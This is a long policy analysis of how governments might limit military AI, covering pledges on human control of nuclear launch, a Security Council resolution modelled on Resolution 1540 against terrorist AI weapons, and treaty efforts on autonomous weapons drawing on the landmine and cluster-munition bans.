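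The United States remained free to change its assurance without anyone's permission, and it did so in April 2010, less than seven months after Resolution 1887. The new version dropped the exception for attacks made in association with a nuclear power, but it excluded states that were breaking their non-proliferation obligations. Most non-nuclear states gained from the change, though Iran probably lost.

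A declaration can, however, bind the state that makes it without any action by the Council. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because its president and ministers had publicly said it would stop and intended their statements to be binding. The exact wording mattered when France announced a new series of underground tests in 1995. New Zealand went back to the Court, which declined to reopen the case because its 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests.

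Cleobury's first step, the pledges, could matter more legally than the second, the resolution. If a president clearly promised never to let a machine order a nuclear launch, other states could argue that the promise was binding from that day. A resolution would mainly add publicity and put the five promises on record together. A government that wanted to keep its options open would choose vaguer wording, and the Council's endorsement would not make that wording any firmer.

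The comparison with 1995 has another weakness. The Council adopted Resolution 984 six days before the start of the conference to decide whether to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The nuclear powers wanted a permanent extension, and the states that had given up nuclear weapons wanted something in return. No such bargain is available for AI, because the five permanent members would mainly be reassuring each other and no other states have anything comparable to offer them.

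### A joint statement instead

Cleobury suggests that the leaders of the five permanent members could put the assurance in a joint statement, either alongside a Council resolution or in place of one if the Council could not agree. The precedent is their January 2022 statement on preventing nuclear war, in which they affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

A joint statement would spare the five permanent members a formal vote and a debate with the elected members, but any one of the five could still block it by refusing to agree. The 2022 statement is also a discouraging precedent. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after signing it, and three days after the invasion began, President Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a special alert. The order did not strictly break the statement, because Russia had not promised to keep its alert levels unchanged, but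 the statement probably reassured few governments by then.

The five permanent members could begin with the P5 process, their regular meetings on nuclear matters. Cleobury's earlier paper suggested adding new technology to the agenda, because explaining one's thinking to rivals itself builds some confidence. The suggestion seems to have had little effect at first. The Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025) reports that a dialogue on nuclear risk, which the five governments sponsor for experts and young scholars, does not cover the connection between AI and nuclear weapons.

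The Council has moved cautiously since its first debate on AI in July 2023, which Cleobury hoped would lead to a resolution. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* discusses a later statement by four countries that left room for the Council to take up AI without making any claim about how to govern it. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, the Council lacks structured access to technical expertise on the risks of AI. That would make a resolution harder to draft, because someone would have to define what counts as using AI in nuclear command, and the elected members would depend heavily on definitions from the states making the pledge.

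### The pledges that exist

States have made a good many promises about military AI without waiting for the Council. None of the ones below is a treaty.

| Pledge | Main content | Who joined | Who stayed out | Written form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, July 2022 | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | United States, Britain, France | China, Russia | Joint published text |
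| REAIM summit, The Hague, February 2023 | Responsible use of military AI, and more discussion of it | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite | Published call to action |
| US Political Declaration, November 2023 | Ten good practices for armed forces | More than 50 states by late 2024, including Britain and France | China, Russia, India | Published text |
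| REAIM summit, Seoul, September 2024 | Human control, including over nuclear weapons | About 60 states, including the United States, Britain and France | China, Russia | Published blueprint |
| Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | United States, China | Open only to these two | Official account of the meeting |
| REAIM summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | Twenty principles, including human responsibility for weapons that use AI | 35 of the 85 states attending | United States, China | Published declaration |
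| Trump and Xi, Washington, September 2026 | Talks on AI and a channel for incidents | United States, China | Open only to these two | A separate statement by each government |
| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, by the US account | United States, China | Open only to these two | No agreed text |

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is mostly a list of sensible practices. States that endorse it agree that their forces should review new systems for legality, test them, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Militaries that already test their weapons properly would have to change little. The declaration uses "should" throughout, and a military that did not follow it would face no penalty.

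The United States published the first version of the best-known pledge on military AI in February 2023. It included a sentence on keeping humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed that November left it out. Cleobury's proposal, which appeared the same month, made that control its central promise.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The first, in The Hague, produced a call to action for better understanding of the technology and for talks that would include private companies, but Cleobury's earlier paper criticised it for not specifying where or how those talks should happen. The second, in Seoul, produced a firmer text that also covered nuclear weapons. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the hosts of the third summit postponed it from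 September 2025 to February 2026.

Support fell from about sixty states to thirty-five as the texts became more specific. China endorsed the document in The Hague but declined the one in Seoul, and by the meeting in A Coruña, Spain, the United States had dropped out as well. This shows that a power can leave this kind of arrangement by not signing the next document, without renouncing the last one. The decline does not prove that states have turned against restraint, because both the texts and the governments differed from one meeting to the next.

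Of the nuclear powers' statements, the one from Lima probably matters most, because it brought in China. The United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep humans in control, while China had reportedly spent months resisting any discussion of nuclear arms. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that Biden and Xi agreed at their meeting, for the first time, that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is clear but covers only that decision, so both countries may still use AI in early warning. Russia joined none of the pledges in the table.

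### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments reached written understandings on AI that contained no promise about weapons. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House published almost the same words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the Chinese version. The main difference is that the American text refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither text defines an AI incident. The term might cover both a drone that strays across a border and a commercial model that helps a hacker, and different people would need to handle each case.

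The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthrough from the visit and described the Chinese statement as a single page with little detail. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability more durable. His view has some merit, because a pledge helps only while both sides keep it, whereas a working hotline is most useful after something has gone wrong, when one side needs to explain quickly that a strike was a mistake.

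The November understanding is bolder, but its terms are much harder to determine. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television the day after the leaders met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as first saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human involved.

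The first of these promises would apply to every drone strike, while the last would let a general approve a campaign and leave software to pick each target. "Involved" is also a weak word, since an officer who spends ten seconds approving a list of targets is involved in attacking them.

The Chinese account does not settle the matter because it does not mention military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, which could apply to power grids as well as missiles. Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the same talks, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Voice of America reported that month that the agreement Bessent described did not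 appear in any written statement released after the talks.

The understanding still has some value. Lima covered only nuclear weapons, whereas a senior American official has now publicly attributed a wider position to both presidents, which critics at home and abroad can quote back at them. But Bessent also insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. If so, it might make an accidental war less likely, but it is not meant to slow the race. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put in writing which of Bessent's versions they meant.

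### Speed, and how a promise becomes a norm

The main advantage of a pledge is that a government can make it quickly. In the best precedent, President George H. W. Bush announced on 27 September 1991 that the United States would withdraw its short-range land-based nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them. Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar promises eight days later. The two countries took thousands of warheads out of service without a treaty. The START treaty on long-range weapons, which they had signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate.

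Speed matters more with AI than it did with warheads because armed forces are adopting the software now. Cleobury describes a debate between people who think it is too soon to regulate, because nobody knows how the technology will develop, and people who think it is already too late. A pledge addresses the first group's concern reasonably well because it can set a principle that holds however the technology develops, such as human control of nuclear launch, and a government can add detail later without reopening a treaty. It addresses the second group's concern less well, since they doubt that states will give up tools their forces already rely on.

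Supporters also expect pledges to build norms, meaning shared expectations about how a decent government behaves. The sentence on nuclear weapons shows how this can happen. Three allies wrote it in 2022, and the United States proposed it to others in early 2023 but then dropped it. About sixty states accepted it in Seoul in 2024, and two months later China agreed, at least verbally, to a shorter version in Lima. By then Biden had issued a memorandum that barred the use of AI to get round the procedures for launching nuclear weapons, and Congress later wrote a similar principle into the defence authorisation act for 2025.

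That is real progress for so short a time, though we can't be sure how much of it the pledges caused. American commanders had their own reasons for not wanting a machine to launch their missiles, and they might have followed the same rule without a pledge.

### Promises that governments can drop or secretly break

The usual objection is that a pledge is worth little if a state can revoke it at will and nobody can verify compliance. Cleobury admits both faults but cites moratoria on nuclear tests as pledges that were useful anyway. Those moratoria are good evidence for the proposal up to a point. All five permanent members had stopped testing by the end of 1996, and they kept to it for decades although the treaty banning tests never entered into force. In October 2025, however, Trump announced on social media that the United States would start testing again "on an equal basis" with other countries.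 Whatever came of it, the announcement showed how little procedure a government has to follow to end such a pledge.

Governments could also trust the test moratoria because seismometers in other countries can detect a sizeable underground explosion, whereas a software change in a command bunker produces no such signal. The promises of 1991 are a closer parallel, since neither side had a right to inspect what the other had done with its short-range weapons, and American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it said it would. According to ORF, an Indian think tank, non-nuclear states argue that the security dilemma is worse because it is hard to verify how far AI has entered nuclear command. A pledge that cannot be verified does little to reassure a government that is already deeply suspicious.

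Cleobury replies that a pledge is a first step, and that the realistic alternative for now is no agreement, not a better one. This is fair, but it would justify almost any pledge, however empty. There is a stronger reply for nuclear launch, because a state has its own reasons to keep that pledge. A leader would gain little from letting a program start a nuclear war, and would give away the most important power of the office by doing so. Rivals have less need to check for cheating when it brings so little benefit.

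The exception is a state that fears an attack could kill its leaders before they can respond. To guard against this, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s, which could pass on the order to retaliate if the leadership had been killed, though it appears to have left the final step to a small crew in a bunker. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides that a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system, but does not specify whether a machine or an officer would carry it out. The states most tempted to automate are thus likely to be those with small arsenals and nervous leaders, and some of them are in the group that Cleobury's resolution would only call on to follow.

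The same reply fails for conventional weapons. Drones that choose their own targets are most useful to an army during a war, when a peacetime promise is easiest to disregard. Compliance with Cleobury's call on all states to keep AI out of decisions to use force would therefore need far more checking than compliance with the nuclear pledge. It would also be harder to check, because thousands of small machines would carry the software.

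Governments could meet part of the objection without admitting inspectors by publishing the rule in their military doctrine and stating whose approval a launch requires. A later government would then have to change the document openly or ignore it and risk a leak. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), the UN General Assembly asked for published policies of this kind on nuclear command in December 2025, but every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against the resolution.

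## A Security Council resolution to keep AI weapons from terrorists

Neither a government's pledge nor a treaty directly binds an armed group. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers promise not to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", which includes terrorists, but a group that builds or steals a weapon does not breach the treaty because it is not a party to it. Treaties restrict such groups only through governments that pass and enforce laws, as the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its members to do. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a legal briefing for the London think tank Chatham House, nevertheless judged that the weapons treaties as a whole dealt inadequately with private activity. The treaties also left gaps wherever a state had not joined.

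Optional protocols on AI would leave more gaps of this kind. A state could decline to join a protocol on terrorism, and a terrorist group could then set up its workshop or rent servers there. The proposal is therefore to use the Security Council, which can bind every UN member at once.

The Council is free not to adopt such a resolution, but if it did, states could not opt out. The duties could be set without an end date, and repealing them would take another resolution, which any permanent member could veto. The five permanent members therefore have a real choice when the Council votes on adopting the resolution, but most other states never do.

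### What Resolution 1540 requires

The model is Resolution 1540, on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. President George W. Bush called for it at the UN in 2003, and an American draft circulated among the permanent members for months, according to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a summary by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. In February 2004 the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a network that had supplied other countries' nuclear programmes, which showed how much a private network could sell. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously that April.

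The text, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), places three main obligations on every state:

1. It must give no support to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, transport or use these weapons or their means of delivery.
2. It must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do any of this, or to help or finance it.
3. It must control the weapons and related materials on its own territory. That means keeping account of them, guarding them, policing its borders and licensing exports, with penalties for violations.

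Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst point out that the resolution's definition of a non-state actor includes an ordinary company that ships chemical weapons without a permit. This breadth would matter for AI because companies build most advanced models.

A committee of all fifteen Council members oversees the resolution and decides by consensus. The Council set up the committee for two years and has since extended its mandate to 2032. The resolution requires states to meet the three obligations but only "calls upon" them to report on the steps they have taken or intend to take. Experts turn the requirements into a long checklist, called a matrix, that helps each government see what it still has to do.

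The committee can do little about a government that does nothing, except report it to the Security Council. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains that the committee's experts have no agreed mandate to approach a state unprompted. They may not suggest how a particular state should best comply, and they have no systematic method for ranking its risks. The resolution carries no sanctions. Early drafts would have authorised states to stop suspect ships by force, but China and others had this removed, and Britain assured the Council that any enforcement would need a new decision.

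### The record since 2004

By August 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had reported, according to a UN summary of that month's Council briefing. The 1540 Committee gave the same figure in November. This is a very high response rate for a request that carries no penalty.

These totals count reports, though, and a state can report on laws it has not yet passed. Other figures suggest that progress on legislation is uneven. Only 48 states had offered national plans for carrying out the main provisions, and 24 had submitted a total of 33 requests for help. The Stimson Center finds that countries with few officials struggle to prioritize the necessary laws among many overlapping international demands. It also cites a survey of governments' official contacts for the resolution, which reached 105 countries and drew 34 replies. Many respondents had difficulty with reporting or were unsure of their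 role.

The committee moves slowly. In 2011 the Council asked it to consider writing a technical guide for governments, and it produced its first, a voluntary guide to export controls, in 2025. In August 2025 it was still trying to agree on a programme of work for a period ending in January 2026. It had no chair at the time of its annual briefing in March 2026 because Council members were disputing the posts, and the United States gave the briefing as that month's Council president, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). The next comprehensive review is due in 2027 and would be the natural occasion to raise AI.

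It is hard to tell how much safer Resolution 1540 has made people. No terrorist has ever set off a nuclear weapon, including before the resolution was adopted in 2004. The resolution works through states, so it offers little protection where a state has lost control. Islamic State, for example, attacked the Syrian town of Marea with sulphur mustard in 2015, when it held territory that no government policed.

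### What armed groups do with AI

Officials often mention terrorists' use of AI but rarely describe it in detail. In August 2026 a senior UN counter-terrorism official told the Council that Islamic State was making increasingly sophisticated use of technology, including AI, encrypted messages, virtual currencies and drones. The UN's summary of the meeting, *Strong International Cooperation, Concrete Action Key to Defeat Da'esh's Expansive, Adaptive Network* (2026), gives no example of AI choosing a target or guiding a weapon.

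According to *Global Governance of Emerging Technologies*, a Just Security article on the Council's counter-terrorism work, terrorist organisations rarely innovate. They adopt new tools gradually, partly because they fear that unfamiliar ones will expose them to the police, but they are skilled at exploiting what is already on sale. They have become especially good at using social media and AI for propaganda, recruitment and organising attacks. Individuals use the same tools. US investigators said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had asked an AI chat program about explosives.

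People who worry about non-state groups getting autonomous weapons usually cite Libya. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones might have hunted down retreating fighters in 2020 without an operator's command. Nicolini's *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* presents this as a case of an AI weapon reaching a non-state group, while noting that the claim of autonomy is contested. The users' non-state status is also doubtful, because the panel attributed the drones to forces on the side of the UN-recognised government in Tripoli, and those forces may well have been acting under a state's authority. If so, Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor would not have covered them.

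In October 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research announced a project on the misuse of AI by armed groups, which may provide better evidence. The project belongs to a new centre on AI, peace and security that, ABC News reports, has funding from all five permanent members of the Council. Funding research does not commit them to voting for binding rules. To write such rules, the Council would first need to know which uses of AI it was trying to stop. On present evidence, most uses by armed groups involve no AI weapon. For example, a resolution modelled on 1540 would not cover a recruiting video made with a commercial program.

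### Two proposals for extending the resolution

*New technologies and AI* (Punzi, 2024) proposes widening Resolution 1540 to explicitly cover AI's effect on the development and spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resolution already covers a small part of this, because it defines means of delivery as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed" to carry such weapons. That would include an autonomous drone built to spray nerve agent. Punzi sees a gap in the coverage of dual-use AI, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, such as a model that can help a chemist design either a medicine or a poison.

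That gap is narrower than Punzi suggests. The third obligation in Resolution 1540 also covers "related materials", which include technology that could help someone make these weapons, if it is covered by a multilateral arrangement or a national control list. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst read this as including dual-use goods. A government that put a pathogen-design model on its control list would therefore arguably have to guard it under the existing resolution. The United States set a partial precedent in January 2025 when it brought the most powerful closed models under its export controls, but it exempted published models and abandoned the rule four months later. The weakness of this route is that each state writes its own list.

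Punzi also suggests that AI could itself become a weapon of mass destruction, partly because it can destabilise a society by spreading convincing falsehoods. This stretches the term too far. Fake videos can do serious harm, but a duty to treat them like nerve gas would give repressive governments a pretext to prosecute their critics.

Nicolini argues that Resolution 1540 cannot be read to cover AI weapons that have no connection to nuclear, chemical or biological ones, because its text is about physical things and states have never treated AI as falling within it. Nicolini gives the Council two options. It could amend Resolution 1540 to add AI to the definitions, require national laws on AI weapons and widen the committee's mandate. Or it could adopt a separate resolution on emerging technology, which would also make states control access to cloud computing for training AI and set up international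 oversight of private developers.

Nicolini thinks amending the existing resolution would avoid the political difficulty of passing a new one. That seems doubtful, because the Council can amend a resolution only by passing another, which needs the same nine votes and faces the same risk of a veto. Amending might even be riskier, since it would reopen a text that nearly every state now accepts, while a separate resolution could fail without damaging the rules on nuclear material.

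### What an AI version would ask of a state

Neither proposal includes a draft text. If the Council kept the structure of Resolution 1540 and added Nicolini's main points, a state would have to do roughly the following:

1. Give no weapons, money, training or computing power to a non-state actor that is seeking an AI weapon.
2. Make it a crime for anyone without state authority to build, hold, transfer or use such a weapon, or to help or pay someone else to do so.
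3. Find out which companies and laboratories on its territory hold dangerous models, and make them protect those models against theft, including theft by their own staff.
4. Require cloud companies to check who is renting large amounts of computing power.
5. License exports of dangerous models and of parts such as guidance computers for drones, and treat an upload or remote access from abroad as an export.
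6. Report to a committee of the Council on the laws it has passed or plans to pass, though here the Council would probably only "call upon" it to do so.

A country with no AI industry could deal with the third item quickly, but it would still need new criminal laws and customs officers who could recognise a guidance computer. The United States and China, which would write the resolution, would have far more to do.

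The resolution's effect would depend on how it defines an AI weapon. Nicolini's definition covers any system, platform or weapon whose critical targeting, navigation, surveillance, analytical or operational functions AI supports. A hobby drone that uses AI to follow its owner arguably meets that definition, and the second item would then make the owner a criminal. Resolution 1540 raised a similar problem. Earlier drafts covered delivery systems "intended" for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but the final text covers only those "specially designed" for them, which protects the ordinary trade in missiles and drones. The same wording would make an AI resolution too narrow, because terrorists mostly adapt commercial products that nobody designed as weapons.

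A more workable rule would ban possessing such equipment for a terrorist purpose, whatever its design. Many countries' terrorism laws already do this, so the second item would then change little in those countries. The case for the resolution would have to depend on its controls on models, computing power and exports.

### Models that anyone can copy

Those controls work best when the dangerous thing is scarce and stays where its owner put it. Nuclear material nearly meets both conditions. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Producing that much takes a reactor or an enrichment plant. Inspectors can weigh the material on site, detectors can pick up some of what is removed, and a theft leaves a shortfall in the inventory.

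An AI model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A thief can copy them without removing the originals, so the owner may not notice. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Nicolini concedes that states can't physically secure AI models as they secure fissile material or nerve agents.

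Many developers also publish their weights on purpose, for anyone to download. The best of these models are only months behind the best closed ones.

Even if every laboratory guarded its closed models perfectly, a group with enough computing power could download an open model about as capable some months later. The real delay could be longer, because benchmarks do not measure how well a model would help a terrorist, and a group also needs skilled people and materials. Even a short delay helps somewhat against cyber attacks, because software companies can use the closed model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have an equally good tool. It helps less against a new pathogen, because a vaccine usually takes longer than that to develop and distribute.

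To do better, the Council would have to restrict publication itself. China has an obvious reason to veto this, since its companies publish the best open models. Poorer countries that rely on free models would see the rule as a way of keeping the technology for the rich. The rule also would not remove the copies already on people's computers.

The analogy with Resolution 1540 partly holds, because that resolution also covers germs, which copy themselves. Governments limit the danger from germs partly by supervising the laboratories and equipment that people need to work with them. The largest AI models similarly need expensive chips, which a group has to buy or rent, and chips are easier to trace than files. Small models don't need such chips. Software that picks out people and vehicles in a video has been free for about a decade and runs on a cheap computer that a drone can carry. The resolution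 would therefore have most effect on the largest models and least on hobby drones that find their own targets, which are the weapon an armed group could most easily build.

### Whether the Council may make law for everyone

Some governments object to the Security Council making general law, whatever the technology. Before 2001 the Council used Chapter VII for particular crises, such as an invasion or a civil war. After the attacks of 11 September it used Resolution 1373 to order all states to take general measures against terrorism, and Resolution 1540 was the second order of that type. States normally make general law by treaty, which binds only those who consent, but in Resolution 1540 the fifteen governments on the Council made law for all 191 UN members.

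India put the objection most sharply in the debate of April 2004. It accepted that time was short, but it was troubled that the Council would both define the rules and supervise them, and asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" India shared the concern about terrorists, and has sponsored a yearly General Assembly resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from them since 2002 (Pandey, 2026, *India Warns Against Sensitive Weapons Technology Reaching Terror-Linked Actors At UN*), but it wanted the wider membership to have a say. Pakistan feared that the reference to Chapter VII might license an attack on a state that failed to comply. Three years later, Indonesia was still uneasy about the Council's role as legislator, and Cuba complained of "deliberately ambiguous provisions".

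The reply is that states consented when they joined the UN. Under the Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and the Council can act on any threat to the peace, even one that doesn't come from a named country. In 2004 the Council declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons such a threat and legislated on that basis. It also held an unusual open meeting at which more than thirty states outside the Council spoke, and all fifteen Council members, including Pakistan, voted in favour. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst give the consultation less weight than the vote, because the bargaining took place in private, at first between the United States and Britain alone, and the open meeting changed very little in the text.

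Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst judged such a resolution by whether states would continue to treat it as binding and carry it out. The 185 reports are good evidence that Resolution 1540 meets the first part of this test. Few governments now dispute that it binds them, whatever they thought of its origins.

The objection would be stronger for AI. In 2004 most states had already renounced nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by treaty, and the Council was extending to private groups a prohibition that was widely accepted for states. No treaty prohibits AI weapons. The Council would have to define them as well as create the duty to keep them from private groups, and apply both to a technology that banks, hospitals and farmers use every day. The permanent members would also be denying armed groups a type of weapon that they themselves are racing to build. That is reasonable, since terrorist groups,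 unlike state armies, don't answer to a government, but it would revive a complaint that Norway made on behalf of many states in 2004, that the best protection against terrorists getting weapons of mass destruction was to destroy the stockpiles.

### Guidance instead of orders

So far the Council has mostly relied on advice to deal with terrorists' use of new technology. In 2022 its Counter-Terrorism Committee, on which all fifteen Council members sit, adopted the Delhi Declaration, a non-binding list of principles. Under these principles, states should stop terrorists from exploiting new technology without stifling innovation, respect human rights, and involve companies, academics and civil society. More detailed non-binding guidance followed on drones in Abu Dhabi in 2023 and on new payment methods in Algiers in 2025.

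Just Security sets out the case for this approach. Detailed rules may be obsolete by the time states enforce them, and terrorists can switch platforms within weeks, but principles can outlast a particular product. Advice can also serve as a stopgap while governments learn how a technology works. Critics, including a UN human rights expert, complain that officials often write such guidance in private.

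The Security Council can impose technology requirements on states when its members are alarmed enough. In 2017, after a series of attacks in Europe by fighters returning from Syria, it required every state to develop systems for collecting fingerprints and other biometric data to identify terrorists. There were no universal rules on using such data, and guidance on privacy came afterwards. A large attack that clearly depended on AI might lead to a resolution just as quickly, again before safeguards had been worked out.

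In practice, a binding resolution may differ less from a recommendation than its legal status suggests. A government that let dealers sell drone guidance computers to anyone would breach the UN Charter only if the resolution were binding, but it would face no automatic penalty either way. A binding resolution would still help officials who want a law passed, because they could tell their parliament that the law was compulsory. It would also give poorer states a stronger claim to assistance.

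The Security Council is not close to adopting such a resolution. On 11 September 2026, the twenty-fifth anniversary of the attacks on the United States, it issued a statement on terrorism. Such statements need the agreement of all fifteen members and create no duties. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) describes the talks beforehand as reportedly tense, partly over the wording on new technology. Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the members expressed concern about terrorists' use of the internet and drones, but the article does not mention AI.

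## The case that binding rules must cover every major power

A resolution aimed at terrorists would leave the permanent members of the Security Council free to build whatever AI weapons they liked. Many critics of optional arrangements want binding limits on those states. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons hope all the major powers will join, but would begin without them. Researchers who fear superintelligent AI think an agreement could fail completely if it left even one capable state unrestrained.

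### Which autonomous weapons a treaty would ban

In October 2023 António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, called on states to finish negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). They repeated the appeal in August 2026, when negotiations had still not begun. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that they asked for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects their operators cannot foresee and on those that target people directly.

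Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, also wants to ban weapons that target people, but it describes the other ban differently, as a prohibition on any autonomous weapon that does not allow "meaningful human control". Examples include a weapon whose users cannot limit where or for how long it operates, and one that could switch to a new type of target mid-mission without anyone's approval.

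All other autonomous weapons would remain legal under restrictions. The ICRC (2026) would limit the types of target and the duration, scale and area of an operation, and would allow these weapons only where no civilians are present. People would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles could probably meet these conditions on the open sea. A drone that searches a city for tanks could not, because civilians live there. A drone that searches for infantry would fall under the outright ban. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC stressed that the organisation was not seeking to prohibit every autonomous weapon (Al-Monitor, 2026).

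The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots have different reasons for banning weapons that target people. The ICRC (2026) is mainly concerned with the laws of war, which protect soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. A machine that fires when its sensors detect a person may not recognise that the person is wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also expects police forces would start to use such weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Stop Killer Robots raises the same concerns and adds a moral one, that a machine which selects people to kill reduces them to data points. Better sensors might one day answer much of the legal objection to using these weapons in war, but they would not answer the moral objection.

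The treaty states are most likely to negotiate would be weaker than either Stop Killer Robots or the ICRC wants. By August 2026 more than seventy states had said they were ready to negotiate from a text by the CCW's expert group. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), that text did not address anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2026) asked for a ban on them at the group's final session, and for a rule that autonomous weapons may attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks.

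### Why they want law and not declarations

The laws of war already forbid attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but they do not mention autonomy. According to Prensa Latina, the UN and the ICRC called for a specific treaty partly because, without one, states can hold different views on how the general rules apply to autonomous weapons. A declaration usually leaves the same room for interpretation. American policy, for example, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate.

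The ICRC (2026) also argues that new rules would let developers know what they may build and spare them costly redesigns. A manufacturer that knows the law before it starts work can build in an off switch and a limit on range. It has less reason to do so if the only constraint is a pledge that the next government may drop. This benefit depends on who joins, though, because a company that sells mainly to the US armed forces would learn little about what it may build from a treaty the United States had rejected.

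Treaties can also impose duties that rarely appear in declarations, such as destroying weapons by a set date. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) notes that a small number of major military powers argued for voluntary commitments, such as manuals and codes of best practice, instead of a treaty. It considers such commitments inadequate to the dangers and urges willing states to negotiate a treaty elsewhere if the CCW cannot produce one. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that the CCW's conference in November 2026 did not open treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots, which counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, had already said that the others should go ahead if some states refused to take part.

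### What the bans on landmines and cluster munitions achieved

Willing states have agreed to weapons bans without the major powers before. After a CCW conference agreed only on tighter rules for landmines, Canada invited 75 states to Ottawa in October 1996 and challenged them to return the following year to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. In December 1997, 121 states signed. Norway led a similar effort against cluster munitions, which scatter many bomblets over a wide area, and 107 states adopted a treaty banning them in Dublin in May 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

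Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that the mine treaty had led to the destruction of more than 55 million mines, and that the number of new victims each year had fallen significantly. States in the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed 99 percent of their declared stocks, or nearly 1.5 million weapons containing 178 million bomblets. Nobody had reported any member using cluster munitions since the treaty's adoption.

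These figures are good evidence that the members kept their promises, but weaker evidence that the treaties caused the change, because the states that valued these weapons least were the most likely to join. The figures also do not show whether a treaty sets a standard for states outside it, which matters most for autonomous weapons.

The record is mixed on whether weapons bans influence countries that have not joined them. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016 and partly blamed the political climate, so the stigma affected a company in a country outside the treaty. But the United States banned exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty against those mines, so the treaty did not cause that ban. The United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in 2024.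 Russia has used both weapons there on a large scale.

Russia's war in Ukraine also led some countries to leave weapons treaties. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine treaty. All five border Russia and cited the threat from it. They had been willing to give up mines while they felt fairly safe, but changed their minds when a neighbour outside the treaty used mines in a major war. This supports the view that binding rules have to cover the major powers, because a power that stays outside a treaty can eventually lead members to leave.

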